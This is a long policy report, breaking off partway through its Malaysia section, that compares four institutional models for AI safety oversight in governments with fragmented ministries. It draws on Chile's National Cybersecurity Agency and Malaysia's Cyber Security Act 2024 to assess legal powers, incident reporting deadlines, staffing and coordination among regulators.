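# Institutional design for AI safety oversight in states with fragmented ministries

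## Fragmented ministries, four models of coordination, and how to judge them

AI safety oversight is the public work of monitoring and testing artificial intelligence systems for serious harm, receiving reports of it and acting on it. In many governments, no single body has the powers to do all of this. They are split among bodies such as a central bank, a health ministry, a telecoms commission and the police, none of which can tell the others what to do. Such a government has fragmented ministries. To oversee AI, it must decide which body leads and what that body may do when another refuses to follow.

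Governments faced the same problem earlier with cybersecurity and personal data, and they have repeatedly used four models: a lead agency, a coordinating ministry, a task force and an independent regulator. Chile, Malaysia, Nigeria, Indonesia, India, Kenya, Brazil and Mexico have all tried at least one. Each must now decide how far the arrangements it built for older risks can cover AI.

### Why AI risk cuts across ministries

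Suppose a foreign company sells access to an AI model. In one country, a bank uses it to sort loan applications, a hospital uses it to summarise patient records, and the tax office uses it to pick returns for audit. The company updates the model, and the new version confuses people who share a surname. The bank turns away good borrowers, a doctor reads another patient's allergy list, and the tax office audits the wrong shopkeepers.

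The central bank may hear of the first error, the health ministry of the second and the finance ministry of the third, and each will reasonably take it for a local fault. A data protection authority, which enforces a personal data law, could have jurisdiction in all three cases, but it probably knows little about lending or medicine. The evidence of a common cause is split among three institutions, and the only people who can repair the model work abroad.

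*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) describes how the United States Congress routinely gives several agencies parts of one job, a situation lawyers call shared regulatory space. Fifteen federal agencies had a role in food safety at the time, and Congress's audit office had found the oversight inconsistent and the coordination ineffective. The paper argues that when no agency is responsible for the whole system, system-wide risks can go unattended. AI adds a complication because a bad update reaches all of a model's users at once, whereas a bad batch of eggs reaches one shop after another.

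Freeman and Rossi distinguish four ways of dividing power, and the surname error involves all of them. The central bank and the data protection authority may both be able to punish the bank for the same mistake, which is concurrent jurisdiction. The central bank and the health ministry do similar work for different industries. The tax office and the data protection authority have different missions but need each other's help to trace the fault. Switching the model off across the country may require approval from several bodies, so any one of them could block it. Freeman and Rossi regard this veto power as the most severe form of the problem.

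The work itself comes down to seven tasks:

1. Monitoring: knowing which AI systems are in use and noticing signs of harm.
2. Testing models before or after release. Some governments give this to an AI safety institute, a public technical body that usually has no enforcement powers.
3. Receiving incident reports, under a duty on companies and public offices to tell an authority about a serious failure or attack within a set time.
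4. Making rules.
5. Enforcing them, by inspections, orders and fines.
6. Responding in a crisis, when hours matter.
7. Dealing with foreign developers, who may have no office or assets in the country.

These tasks call for different arrangements. Incident reports are most useful when they all go to one body, which could then notice that a bank and a hospital have the same problem. Testing needs rare specialists, and a country with twenty of them would waste them by spreading them across ten ministries. Enforcement in a hospital, however, needs people who know hospitals. *NEPA, the ESA, and the Tradeoffs of Interagency Coordination* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2019), a study of two American environmental laws, recommends judging the allocation of authority function by function for much the same reason. A companion chapter, *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, warns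 against treating overlap and coordination as the same thing. Two bodies may work together well or not at all, whether or not their powers overlap.

### Four models

The models differ in who holds the legal power, who pays, who appoints the head, and who can overrule whom. The table shows the pure forms, but real bodies often mix them.

| Model | Who holds legal power | Who pays | Who appoints the head | Who can overrule whom |
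|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead agency | One specialised body, under its own law, across all sectors | The national budget, often through a parent ministry | The president or a minister, who can usually dismiss the head | The agency can bind other bodies on its subject; the government can replace its head |
| Coordinating ministry | The ministry in its own field; other ministries keep theirs | The ministry's ordinary budget, in competition with its other programmes | The head of government, who picks the minister | The ministry cannot overrule its equals; only the cabinet or head of government can |
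| Task force | Each member keeps its own; the group usually has none | The members, mostly by lending staff | The president, the cabinet or the ministry that convenes it | The group recommends; members can ignore it and the convener can dissolve it |
| Independent regulator | One body, under its own law, with power to investigate and penalise | A protected budget, from fees or a separate vote of the legislature | The executive, often with the legislature's consent, for a fixed term | Ministers cannot change its decisions; courts can, and the legislature can rewrite its law |

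A lead agency can also work through sector leads, which are ministries or regulators that apply common rules in their own industries. The aim is to keep specialist knowledge, such as a hospital inspector's, while one body makes the final decisions.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires each member state to name authorities to enforce it. *Emerging models of national competent authorities under the EU AI Act* (Parisini and Dervishaj, 2025) classifies the early choices in a similar way, as centralised (one government authority), unified (one independent authority) or fragmented (several authorities). The first two correspond roughly to a lead agency and an independent regulator. The third does not specify how the authorities coordinate, which is the main question for a government with fragmented ministries.

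### What coordination takes

*The challenge of policy coordination* (Peters, 2018) lists the reasons why coordination fails even though officials rarely oppose it in principle. Ministries guard their budgets and staff. Offices hoard information because it gives them power. Performance targets reward each organisation for its own results, and professional training gives each its own idea of what the problem is. In a coalition, rival parties may run the ministries that need to cooperate. Sometimes one office forgets another. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the new US Department of Homeland Security announced that Americans would need passports to travel to Canada and Mexico, but failed to tell the State Department, which then had millions of passports to issue.

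Peters also reprints a nine-step scale that the public administration scholar Les Metcalfe devised for the European Union in 1994. On the lowest step, ministers decide alone. On the next four steps, they exchange information, consult one another, avoid open divergence, and search for agreement. On the sixth, someone arbitrates their differences. The last three steps are limits on what ministers may do, central priorities, and a single government strategy. Peters expects very few groups of organisations to reach the top.

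Ministries can complete the first five steps of this scale through goodwill, but the sixth, arbitration, needs a person or body that can overrule a minister. Two of the four models, the coordinating ministry and the task force, normally lack one. Freeman and Rossi similarly concluded that American agencies expecting to gain from working together can often do so without strong central authority, but that high conflict calls for a designated arbiter.

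Coordination has drawbacks too. Peters points out that specialised ministries exist for good reasons, that pooling data on citizens can threaten their privacy, and that some duplication is sensible where failure would be grave, as when a state runs several sets of sensors to detect an attack. Freeman and Rossi also list insurance against one agency's failure as a benefit of shared power. In the surname example, a health ministry that tests the model for itself might catch what a central AI agency missed, and a reform that gave everything to one body would remove that second check.

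### The case for and against each model

A lead agency is attractive because one body can see how banks, hospitals and the tax office all use AI. It can also gather scarce specialists, receive every report, and be held responsible when things go wrong. The case for a lead agency is strong for crisis response and testing.

The main objection to a merger is that the same disputes may continue inside the new department. Congress combined more than forty agencies into the Department of Homeland Security, and Freeman and Rossi found that the disputes over jurisdiction persisted, to the point where auditors worried about the safety of officers on drug investigations. Peters makes the same observation about the US Department of Defense, whose four armed services have kept separate cultures since 1947. Mergers are also hard to pass because legislators, officials and interest groups defend the existing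 division of responsibilities. Freeman and Rossi thought the 2002 merger was possible only because of the sense of emergency. A lead agency that leaves sector regulators (the authorities for single industries) in place avoids much of this resistance, but it then has to persuade bodies that are older and richer than itself.

A coordinating ministry is quicker to arrange because it already has staff, a budget and a seat in cabinet, and a decree may be enough to give it the job. However, its other work can make it less impartial. Peters writes that governments usually turn to the centre for coordination, partly because people there have no loyalty to a particular department. This is fairly true of finance ministries and prime ministers' offices, but not of a digital or industry ministry. If the ministry is also courting AI companies for investment, other ministries have reason to doubt that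 it will be strict with those companies. It also cannot compel other ministries to cooperate. If the health ministry declines to share its incident reports, the coordinating minister can complain to the head of government, who may not want to settle disputes about software.

Task forces cost almost nothing, leave expertise in the existing ministries, and can do good work on a narrow question. In 2009 and 2010, a US working group set out to agree on a dollar figure for the damage done by a ton of carbon dioxide, which agencies would use to weigh the costs and benefits of rules. Agencies had been using figures from 0 to 68 dollars. The group settled on a common range with a central estimate of 21 dollars, and Freeman and Rossi thought the process exemplary in many ways. It helped that the question had a numerical answer and that two offices close to the president ran the meetings. Agreeing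 on a definition of an AI incident, or on a common reporting form, would be a task of about that size.

Task forces have more trouble with harder questions. Members who must all agree tend to settle on the lowest common denominator, as Peters warns, and a group without its own staff depends on people whose careers lie elsewhere. Written agreements between agencies do not solve this, because courts can rarely enforce them and agencies may forget to update them. Whoever convenes a task force can also end it. Jimmy Carter created a council in 1978 to keep American regulations from conflicting, and it ended when Ronald Reagan took office.

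Legislators can give such a group a basis in law, as the US Congress did in 2010 with the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which has legal authority to resolve some disputes among financial regulators. But Bijal Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, argues that laws requiring agencies to coordinate can make it less clear who in the executive is answerable, and can partly insulate ordinary agencies from the president.

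The usual case for an independent regulator is that it reassures investors. A company that builds a power station wants to know that the next government will not rewrite the tariff, and *The Challenge* (2018), a summary of research at the University of New South Wales, gives this as the reason large developing countries have set up such bodies. AI adds another reason, because in the example the state itself uses the faulty model. A regulator whose head the finance minister can dismiss will find it awkward to order the tax office to stop using it. The EU's AI Act accordingly requires national authorities to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias".

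Independence makes coordination harder, however. Freeman and Rossi note that US presidents have less leverage over independent agencies because they cannot freely appoint and remove the agencies' leaders. An independent body may also be left out of crisis team meetings.

Protected status also doesn't take the politics out of a regulator's decisions. *Civil society and the regulatory state of the South* (Hochstetler, 2012) describes how civic groups monitor and contest regulators that were supposed to be independent of political actors. A body's independence on paper (formal independence) can differ from its independence in practice (actual independence), which is what matters to the tax office's victims.

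### Bodies that copy the form without the function

Most of this theory grew out of rich countries with long-established bureaucracies, and the eight countries differ from them in ways that could matter more than the choice of model. In *Understanding the rise of the regulatory state of the South*, a 2012 article on water, electricity and telecoms regulators, Navroz Dubash and Bronwen Morgan stress three conditions that set the South apart. International lenders pressed governments to create regulatory agencies, which often had only weak ties to local politics. Services were so poor that fights over who should get them drew in courts and civic groups. And state capacity was limited, both in a "thin" sense (money, staff, training) and in a "thick" one (the ability to deal with many competing interests at once). An AI regulator can lack either kind of capacity, so one with plenty of engineers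 may still be unable to stand up to a telecoms company or a ministry.

Dubash and Morgan's later book, *The Rise of the Regulatory State of the South*, treats such agencies as places where governments send politically charged decisions under a technical label. UNSW lists six factors that the editors expect to shape the result: redistributive politics, crisis, the nature of the sector, relations with other actors, bureaucratic process, and whether the country is democratic or authoritarian. Someone drafting an AI law can influence only one or two of these.

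*Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) gives a harsher account of how governments can reform for decades without becoming more capable. It attributes this partly to "isomorphic mimicry", a term from the sociology of organisations. An office copies the outward form of a successful foreign one, including its law and organisation chart, and gains legitimacy from the resemblance whether or not it does the work. In the Solomon Islands, a major aid mission built a state-of-the-art courthouse that the court used twice in its first year, while the backlog of cases reached 800. Mozambique reformed its public finances on international lines, and assessors gave it an average grade of B for the changes on paper and C for what officials did in practice.

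The second part is "premature load bearing", which means giving a young organisation too many tasks, and tasks that are too complex, before it can handle them, so that it fails and loses the support it needed in order to learn. Pritchett and colleagues calculated each country's average yearly progress since independence. At that pace, the fifteen weakest states would need an average of 672 years to reach Singapore's level. The exercise makes it hard to believe that a new agency will be working well within two budget cycles, even though the underlying scores are subjective and a straight-line projection over seven centuries has no predictive value. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock later wrote in *Looking like a state* that "looks like" comes to substitute for "does".

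Pritchett and colleagues want countries to copy quickly where a problem has a universal technical solution, such as a vaccine. Some AI oversight tasks come close to having such solutions. A test for whether a model helps people make weapons, or a form for reporting an incident, should work about as well in Nairobi as in London. But deciding whether to make a hospital stop using a tool that its overworked doctors depend on requires local judgement, which a foreign statute will not supply. Copying should therefore be safest for testing and reporting, and riskiest for enforcement.

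India created many specialised regulators from the 1990s onwards, hoping that they would behave differently from government departments. In *Regulation in India*, a preliminary paper for an economic policy conference, Jaitly and Shah (2026) argue that many became intrusive because their founding laws gave officials wide powers with few checks, and officials responded to those incentives. They would start with statutes that set clear objectives and require reasoned orders, fair hearings and a right of appeal. Pritchett and colleagues would probably worry that a weak state can imitate a well-drafted statute.

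The two positions can be partly reconciled. Checks in the law matter only if courts, complainants or legislators use them, and a country's record can show whether they do. Jaitly and Shah favour a small role for the state in markets, and their paper concerns economic regulation, where officials doing too much is a familiar danger. In AI safety, officials who do nothing may be the more common problem.

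### Six tests

A fair comparison has to look at what each body does as well as what its law provides. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) scores eight jurisdictions' AI policies, but states that its method measures policy on paper and does not estimate enforcement. The six tests below cover both law and practice wherever records allow.

1. Legal authority. Can the body demand information, inspect, order a system off the market and impose a penalty, and does that reach ministries and foreign companies? The statute in force answers this, as opposed to a bill or a strategy. The first order or fine shows whether the power is real.

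2. Capacity, meaning money and staff. The evidence is the budget the body received, the people in post against the posts approved, and how many of them have technical training. The AI Act gives a useful benchmark, since it requires permanent staff who understand AI, data, privacy, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety. Even Europe has struggled with the preliminaries. By Parisini and Dervishaj's account, 19 of the 27 member states had taken no official legislative step to name their authorities by April 2025, four months before the deadline.

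3. Independence. Formal independence is a matter of who appoints and dismisses the head, for how long, and who controls the budget. Signs of actual independence include a head who serves out the full term and a ruling against a ministry or a state-owned company. A body that has never decided against the government may be well behaved or may be afraid, and the record will not always tell which.

4. Coordination with other bodies. Metcalfe's scale supplies the measure. Minutes, joint rules and shared incident data show how high a group has climbed. The most telling evidence is a dispute between two authorities: who settled it, and how long that took.

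5. Speed in an incident. The law may set a deadline for reports, but the hours or days between the event, the report and the first public action matter more. AI incidents with a full public record are scarce, so large cyberattacks and data leaks have to stand in for them.

6. Survival of political change. After an election or a change of minister, did the body keep its law, its budget, its head and its caseload? A body may last in name while losing the other four.

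The scores are not summed, because a good result on one test cannot make up for a complete failure on another. A regulator with strong powers but no staff cannot use those powers. Some tests also conflict. Features that protect a body from ministers tend to distance it from the cabinet, where ministers settle their differences, and a crisis unit in the president's office may be fast for the same reason it is unlikely to outlast the president.

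The eight cases were chosen because they tried one of the models, so they provide little evidence of how often any model succeeds. A country with strong courts and a stable party system may be more likely both to create an independent regulator and to run any kind of body well, so a good result there would be weak evidence that independence helped. Several of the eight use more than one model at a time, which makes it harder still to credit any one model with the result. *Policy coordination and integration* (2020) argues for adding large statistical comparisons to case studies in this field, along with closer work on causal mechanisms.

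Case studies can do that second job by tracing how an unfilled post on a commission leaves complaints undecided, or how a regulator's dependence on a ministry's budget shapes which companies it investigates. A single case can also refute a general claim. If one legislature abolishes a regulator that had every formal protection, formal protection does not guarantee survival, whatever happened in the other seven countries.

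## Chile: a lead cybersecurity agency

Of the eight countries, Chile comes closest to having a pure lead agency, which took ten years to build. In April 2015 President Michelle Bachelet's government set up an interministerial committee on cybersecurity, which approved the first national policy, for 2017 to 2022. Sebastián Piñera's government created an incident response team for the public sector in 2018, and a bill went to Congress in early 2022. Congress passed it under Gabriel Boric, and the National Cybersecurity Agency (ANCI, from its Spanish initials) started work on 1 January 2025. In a speech that ANCI published after its first year, its director, Daniel Álvarez Valenzuela, credited the result to the support of three successive governments.

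The agency grew out of a task force, and presidents of the left and the right kept the project going for a decade. A government that copies the Chilean statute will not have had that preparation.

### What ANCI can order, inspect and fine

ANCI's powers come from Law 21.663, the *Ley Marco de Ciberseguridad* (Diario Oficial, 2024). The law covers providers of essential services, including power, fuel, water, telecoms, transport, banking, hospitals and digital services, and the whole state administration from ministries to municipalities. ANCI can set standards that bind all of them and issue binding instructions to individual institutions. If it tells a ministry to correct a breach, the ministry must act. Its inspectors can order audits, demand documents and call anyone from a director to a junior employee to testify.

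During a serious incident ANCI can also demand access to an institution's networks. A private company may refuse, and ANCI then needs permission from a judge of the Santiago Court of Appeals. Public bodies have no such right. Every year the court draws two judges by lot for this work. For these requests every hour of every day counts as working time, and an appeal goes to the top of the next day's list. If ANCI wants to restrict the use of a network, it must act jointly with the authority for that sector. This arrangement is a sensible way to combine speed with a check on officials, and it would suit an order to switch off a faulty AI system, but it depends on courts that can sit at short notice.

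The law sets fines in a tax unit that follows inflation. The ceiling for the gravest breaches is 20,000 units, or 40,000 for an "operator of vital importance", an institution whose failure would do serious damage. At late-November 2026 rates, 40,000 units were worth about 2.9 billion pesos, or 2.8 million dollars. Failing to report an incident is a serious breach, with ceilings half as high. Giving ANCI plainly false information when it needs that information to manage an incident is in the gravest class. Fines go to the treasury, so ANCI does not benefit financially from imposing them. The deputy director decides each case, which partly separates punishment from rule-making by the director. Companies can appeal to the courts.

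ANCI is not an independent regulator, although it has its own legal personality and assets, and the state recruits its director through the competitive system for senior officials. It answers to the president through the Ministry of Public Security and is funded from the annual budget, and Law 21.663 adds no special protection against dismissal for the director. Its reach is also limited. The armed forces have their own response team in the defence ministry, which passes incidents on to ANCI only if doing so does not endanger national defence. Congress, the courts and other autonomous bodies come under special regimes. By the end of 2025 ANCI had signed agreements on incident reporting with the Senate, the Constitutional Court and the judiciary.

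### Living with the sector regulators

If ANCI wants every bank to follow a new password rule, it must send the relevant information to the banks' supervisor, the Financial Market Commission, and ask for a report. ANCI must take the report into account in its reasons but need not agree with it. If the commission doesn't report within 30 days, ANCI can go ahead. The commission must likewise consult ANCI when its own rules affect cybersecurity. In an emergency, either body may act at once, as long as it sends the other its documents within three days. This arrangement is only consultation, the third step on Metcalfe's nine-step scale.

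The law lets a sector authority keep control of cybersecurity in its industry if its rules have effects at least equivalent to ANCI's. In that case the sector rules prevail, and the sector authority inspects and punishes under its own procedures. ANCI therefore leads by default, and has the most power where the existing regulator is weak or has written no cybersecurity rules. Malaysia, by comparison, works through sector leads under its central agency.

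Before anyone can decide that two sets of rules are equivalent, ANCI and the sector authority must issue a joint rule on how to judge equivalence. This is a weak point in the design, because the two are most likely to disagree here and the articles on coordination name nobody to settle the matter. In ANCI's summary of its 2025 public consultation, small life insurers complained that they would carry a double burden because the Financial Market Commission already supervises them. Others asked for joint rules to prevent duplication and gaps. Companies would not be penalized twice for the same facts, since the law applies only the heaviest penalty when those facts break several laws.

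If an attack could disturb the financial system, ANCI's response team must coordinate with the Financial Stability Council, a body of financial authorities, but in urgent cases the team can act without waiting for an answer.

The interministerial committee still exists and now has a basis in law. ANCI's director chairs it, and its other members are seven undersecretaries and the head of the intelligence agency. It advises the president and coordinates the national policy, but it cannot give orders to its members' ministries. It is still a task force, but its chair has their own staff and legal powers.

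### Choosing the operators of vital importance

Most of ANCI's early work went into deciding which institutions belong in the top category. To qualify, an institution must provide a service that depends on computer networks and whose disruption would significantly affect public safety, essential services or the work of the state. Institutions in this category face the doubled fines and must run a security management system, obtain certificates for their continuity plans, hold drills, train their staff and appoint a cybersecurity delegate to deal with ANCI.

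The first list took a little over six months:

1. On 30 May 2025 ANCI opened the process. It split the sectors into two stages because, by its own account, its staff and technology were limited.
2. It asked the authorities for each sector to report on the institutions in their field, and reviewed a universe of about 60,000.
3. It put 1,712 institutions on a provisional list and took comments from 16 September to 16 October. For public bodies, the law calls for a report from the finance ministry.
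4. In mid-December it published a final list of 915.

The slides for the director's speech, Álvarez Valenzuela, in *Primer Balance Anual*, break the 915 down by sector.

| Sector | Operators designated | Share of the sector's institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Digital services and infrastructure | 413 | 0.7% |
| State administration | 158 | 51% |
| Energy | 147 | 17% |
| Health | 114 | 26.9% |
| Finance | 34 | 18% |
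| Telecoms | 29 | 3.8% |
| State-owned companies | 20 | 69% |

If 413 companies are 0.7% of the digital sector, that sector had about 59,000 institutions, nearly all of the 60,000. In the other six sectors together, ANCI picked about 500 institutions from roughly 2,600, a far more manageable job for a small agency.

ANCI removed nearly half of the institutions on the provisional list. Some clinics had argued that they could continue haemodialysis if their computers failed. Small electricity companies said that nobody would notice their absence, and software resellers said that responsibility lay with the software's maker. In his speech, the director answered some of these objections by explaining that an institution also depends on its networks if it needs them to keep information confidential and accurate. The totals don't show whether ANCI made the cuts because it listened to the objections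 or because the provisional list had been drawn up carelessly.

The second stage covered fuel, water, transport, post, social security and medicines, plus some institutions that the first stage had missed. The law firm Carey, in *National Cybersecurity Agency publishes first Operators of Vital Importance qualification procedure* (2026), puts the provisional number of operators at 372. ANCI received 179 comments and in July 2026 approved the final list, which added 239 operators and brought the total to 1,154.

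ANCI's (2026) resolution closing this stage shows how the cooperation worked in the fuel sector. The electricity and fuels inspectorate, the energy commission and the energy ministry jointly applied ANCI's method to the companies they regulate and sent in a list of names. The maritime and civil aviation authorities reported separately on port terminals and aircraft fuel. The energy bodies also shared studies from the procedure that decides which companies' workers may not strike, because those studies had already examined how much a gas pipeline stoppage would harm the country.

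ANCI then applied five criteria: how many people a failure would hurt, whether another provider could step in, whether the institution is the only provider, how much other services depend on it, and its role in the economy. An institution had to meet only one. The same criteria would work for AI. If forty hospitals use one company's model to summarise patient records, the company scores highly on dependence even if it employs few people.

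### Three hours to report

Since 1 March 2025 every provider of essential services, whether or not it is on the list, has had to report significant incidents to ANCI. An incident is significant if it could interrupt an essential service, harm people's health or affect systems that hold personal data. The provider must send a first alert within three hours of learning of the incident, an update within 72 hours, and a final report within 15 days of the alert. A vital operator whose essential service is affected has 24 hours for the update and must adopt an action plan within seven days. The European Union's equivalent rules allow 24 hours for the first warning.

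A three-hour reporting deadline is hard for a small town hall to meet, so ANCI designed its form to ask what has stopped working without requiring the cause. By the end of 2025, 3,258 institutions had registered on the platform. An AI incident form could also ask about visible effects, since a hospital clerk can see the wrong name on a record long before anyone traces the fault to a model update.

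In a speech, the director put the number of reports in 2025 at more than 400. *Servicios esenciales bajo ciberataque* (Roa Núñez, 2026) cites an official letter, which a journalist later obtained through a transparency request, that lists 213 incidents of significant effect that year. The most likely explanation is that the director counted every report and the letter includes only those that met the legal threshold, but neither source explains its method. Comparing caseloads between countries therefore requires checking what each regulator counts.

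Chile had recorded 566 significant incidents in 2026 by 15 October, and the monthly average had risen from about 21 to about 60. People familiar with the figures told Roa Núñez that more institutions had begun to report, and that they saw no evidence that attackers using AI had caused the increase in Chile. Incidents in electricity transmission rose from two to 17, and those at digital service providers from about eight to more than 60. The figure for banks stayed at about seven, which may reflect good defences, or banks may be slower to report to a newer authority.

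Between March and December 2025, 41% of reports to ANCI concerned compromised accounts, while 18 cases involved ransomware, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand money. The director concluded that weak passwords, deceptive emails and human error were the main risks, and used this to promote a list of "9 basics" as a minimum standard. In May 2026, ANCI's *Aprueba y da inicio a la consulta pública de la normativa* (2026) opened a 30-day consultation on making basic standards compulsory. The resolution cites only the agency's legal duties as grounds, so any influence from the reports is an inference, though a plausible one, because the share of compromised accounts made password security an obvious place to start.

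It is much harder to judge how well ANCI responds once an alert arrives, because the law makes its records secret. Outsiders see annual totals but learn little about what happens in the hours between an attack and the first useful action.

### Forty-four people

ANCI had a staff of 44 at the end of 2025. Its 2026 budget is 4,782 million pesos, or about 4.6 million dollars, according to *Informe ejecución trimestral periodo 2026* (2026), a report by Dipres, the government's budget office. About half, 2,398 million pesos, is for staff, and most of the rest is for goods and services.

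The budget comes to about 4.1 million pesos, or 4,000 dollars, a year for each of the 1,154 operators. If the headcount has not changed, there is one employee for every 26 operators, and the same staff must also deal with the thousands of other institutions that must report incidents, run training courses, visit schools and maintain the state's secure network. These figures understate the resources somewhat, because a loan from the Inter-American Development Bank paid for part of the incident monitoring, the software platforms and the designation process. Even so, ANCI clearly cannot inspect every operator thoroughly each year. It will have to choose which ones to visit, and its statement of objectives, the *Ficha de identificación año 2026-2026*, accordingly includes a periodic inspection plan.

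The three achievements that the director called indispensable in 2025 were a working agency, a reporting platform and a first list of operators. These are foundations, and enforcement is harder. ANCI kept its law and budget after José Antonio Kast became president in March 2026, and it finished the second list under his government. Its leadership has been less stable. One acting director signed the May resolution, and by October another, Michelle Bordachar, was speaking for the agency (ANCI, 2026). An acting head can run an agency but may hesitate to confront a ministry or a large bank.

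The World Bank classes Chile as a high-income country, which limits what poorer states can learn from the case. The institutions around ANCI are harder to reproduce than its funding, since 4.6 million dollars is within reach of many governments and Chile borrowed for part of the work. ANCI relied on sector regulators that could write technical reports on hundreds of companies, on judges available at night, and on a national digital identity that institutions already used to log in. Where the energy regulator has three overworked engineers, a lead agency must either analyze the sector itself or accept a poor list of operators. A poorer state would do better to start with one or two sectors and a reporting form than with 1,154 operators.

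### Has designation outrun practice?

Outsiders are often the first to find security holes. A student who notices that a hospital's website exposes patients' records, for example, needs to know whom to tell. Many organisations publish a contact for such reports in a small file called security.txt at a standard web address. In May 2026, Mellafe checked how many of Chile's first 915 vital operators had this file (*The Coverage Gap*, 2026).

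Mellafe, who works at the security research outfit Reizan, matched about 98.7% of the operators' tax numbers to their web domains and looked for a valid file on each, without trying to break into anything. Sixteen operators (1.7%) had the file. About a third of these were Chilean sites of foreign technology companies that had inherited it from their parent, and fewer than ten of the sixteen ran physical infrastructure. None of the four major banks or the two biggest telecoms companies had one. Mellafe also found that 766 operators (84%) had faulty settings for email authentication, the checks that make it harder to forge a sender's address.

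Mellafe concludes that Chile has a framework on paper without the practical means to make it work, which is the worry Pritchett and colleagues raise about form without function. The study puts a number on this problem, but the number should be treated with caution. The study's definition of a reporting channel includes a security mailbox advertised on a website or a public bug bounty, but its census looked only for a contact file, so some operators that fail the test may be easy enough to reach. The paper also estimates that 26 operators meet its most demanding standard and that virtually all of these meet the basic one, which cannot be right if only 16 operators meet the basic standard. The comparison with rates above 90% in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Denmark is unsound because the foreign figures that the paper describes concern email authentication, not contact files.

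These objections don't undermine the count of files, and Mellafe released the data so that others can check it. The count measures how operators behaved five months after designation, when many of their duties were still new. It also suggests inexpensive steps for ANCI. Mellafe argues that the agency can already order proper email settings without a new law and could publish a register of operators' security contacts.

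At a police seminar in October 2026, ANCI presented a public site where anyone can anonymously report incidents and vulnerabilities. The law already required the agency to keep these reporters' identities secret. A student who wants to warn a hospital about a vulnerability can now use the site, but her report goes through an office of 44 people first, and the hospital still needs someone who will read it.

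### Who would oversee AI

Chile's AI bill, which Boric's ministers sent to Congress in May 2024, would sort AI systems by risk. As introduced, it would make a new data protection agency, rather than ANCI, responsible for inspections and fines. Law 21.719 of December 2024 created that agency and set 1 December 2026 as the date the new data protection regime takes effect. The agency has no record of inspections or fines by which to judge it.

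Law 21.663 gives a good reason to look beyond ANCI. It defines an incident as an event that harms the confidentiality or integrity of information, the working of networks, or authentication, and it counts information as intact unless someone has altered or destroyed it without permission. The hospital might have to report the faulty model update that confuses people who share a surname, because a doctor saw another patient's data. The bank that turned away good borrowers probably would not, because nobody broke in and every system was running. A data protection authority has a better claim to both cases, since both involve the misuse of personal details. It would have a weaker claim to a model that gives dangerous advice without using anyone's data.

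The drawback is that Chile would start again with a new body, when ANCI already has a working platform, a list of critical institutions and experience of chasing sector regulators for reports. The two agencies' responsibilities will also overlap, for example when criminals steal a hospital's AI system along with its patient files. For such cases, Law 21.663 requires ANCI to try to arrange a single window through which an institution that must report to several authorities can notify them all at once.

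## Malaysia: a central agency working through sector leads

Chile's law lets some sector authorities keep control of their own industries, whereas Malaysia's makes them part of the central system. Under the *Cyber Security Act 2024* (Laws of Malaysia, 2024), a central agency sets minimum requirements and investigates attacks, while a sector lead in each industry chooses which organisations must comply and writes their detailed rules. In July 2026 the government proposed a similar division of work for AI.

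The central agency is the National Cyber Security Agency (NACSA), which belongs to the National Security Council in the Prime Minister's Department. The Cyber Security Act 2024, which took effect on 26 August 2024, gives its powers to NACSA's chief executive. It has no clause on how the government appoints or dismisses the chief executive, or on the agency's staff or budget. NACSA therefore has strong legal powers but almost no formal independence.

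### A committee that can overrule a ministry

The National Cyber Security Committee is the top body, and the prime minister chairs it. Its members include the ministers for finance, foreign affairs, defence, home affairs, and communications and digital matters, and the heads of the armed forces and the police. The committee decides policy and can direct the chief executive and every sector lead. Unlike most task forces, it has an arbiter, the prime minister, which puts Malaysia on the sixth step of Metcalfe's scale, at least formally.

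Ministries may find it hard to bring disputes to the committee that arbitrates them, though. The prime minister decides how often it meets, with no minimum. The ministers for health, energy and transport have no seats, although the Act lists all three fields as critical sectors. A health minister who objected to a NACSA requirement could attend only if the committee invited her.

The chief executive can issue directives to sector leads, critical operators and government bodies, and can demand information from anyone, regardless of other laws. Refusing can bring a fine of 200,000 ringgit, three years in prison or both. Anyone who complies is protected from prosecution and lawsuits over the disclosure itself. This addresses a common excuse for withholding information, since a hospital could hand over its logs without fear of liability for breaching patient confidentiality.

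The Act binds the federal and state governments but exempts them from prosecution, which leaves a large gap. If a ministry ignores a directive, the remedy is political and depends on whether the prime minister is willing to confront the minister.

### Sector leads and their codes

The Act lists eleven sectors, including banking, energy and agriculture. The prime minister, as the minister responsible for cybersecurity, appoints the sector leads on the chief executive's recommendation. According to NACSA, the first appointments took effect on 11 September 2024, about two weeks after the Act did. A sector can have several leads. The law firm CMS reports that the communications ministry, the digital ministry and the telecoms regulator all lead the information, communication and digital sector. The Act does not specify which lead prevails if they disagree, so authority can be fragmented even within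 a single sector.

Each sector lead designates the organisations that run critical computer systems, meaning systems whose disruption would harm an essential service or the work of government. It also monitors whether those operators carry out their duties and writes the sector's code of practice, which sets out the security measures they must take.

The Act contains several safeguards against eleven incompatible codes:

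1. The lead must consider the views of operators and of any other regulator that supervises them.
2. The chief executive can endorse a code only if it meets or exceeds the minimum in NACSA's directive, and must give reasons for a refusal. The code has no effect without this endorsement.
3. If the lead also issues cybersecurity rules under another law, such as a banking statute, it must keep them consistent with the code.
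4. An operator may use different measures if it convinces the chief executive that they protect its systems at least as well.

The chief executive decides what counts as equal protection, so Malaysia avoids the joint rule that could stall Chile's system. The arrangement is weaker when a lead fails to write a code. This is an offence with a maximum fine of 100,000 ringgit, but a ministry cannot be prosecuted for it.

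An operator that makes a change affecting the security of a critical system must tell its sector lead within 30 days of finishing. The lead must inform the chief executive, who can order a new risk assessment. A similar rule for AI models would alert an authority to updates like the one that confused people who share a surname. But a hospital could report such an update only if the foreign developer told it about the change.

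### One attack on a power company

If an engineer at a power company in Peninsular Malaysia finds that intruders have entered the system that controls its substations, the Attorney General's Chambers' *Cyber Security (Notification of Cyber Security Incident) Regulations 2024* (2024) set the deadlines for reporting the incident.

1. The company must immediately notify the chief executive of NACSA and the lead for the energy sector. A suspected attack is enough to trigger the duty.
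2. By three in the afternoon, it must describe the type and severity of the attack, when it learned of it and how. The report goes through NACSA's online system, the National Cyber Coordination and Command Centre System.
3. The chief executive must send an authorised officer to investigate. This may be a police officer or another public official whom the minister has authorised. The officer can search the premises with a magistrate's warrant, or without one if waiting could cost evidence, and can demand passwords.
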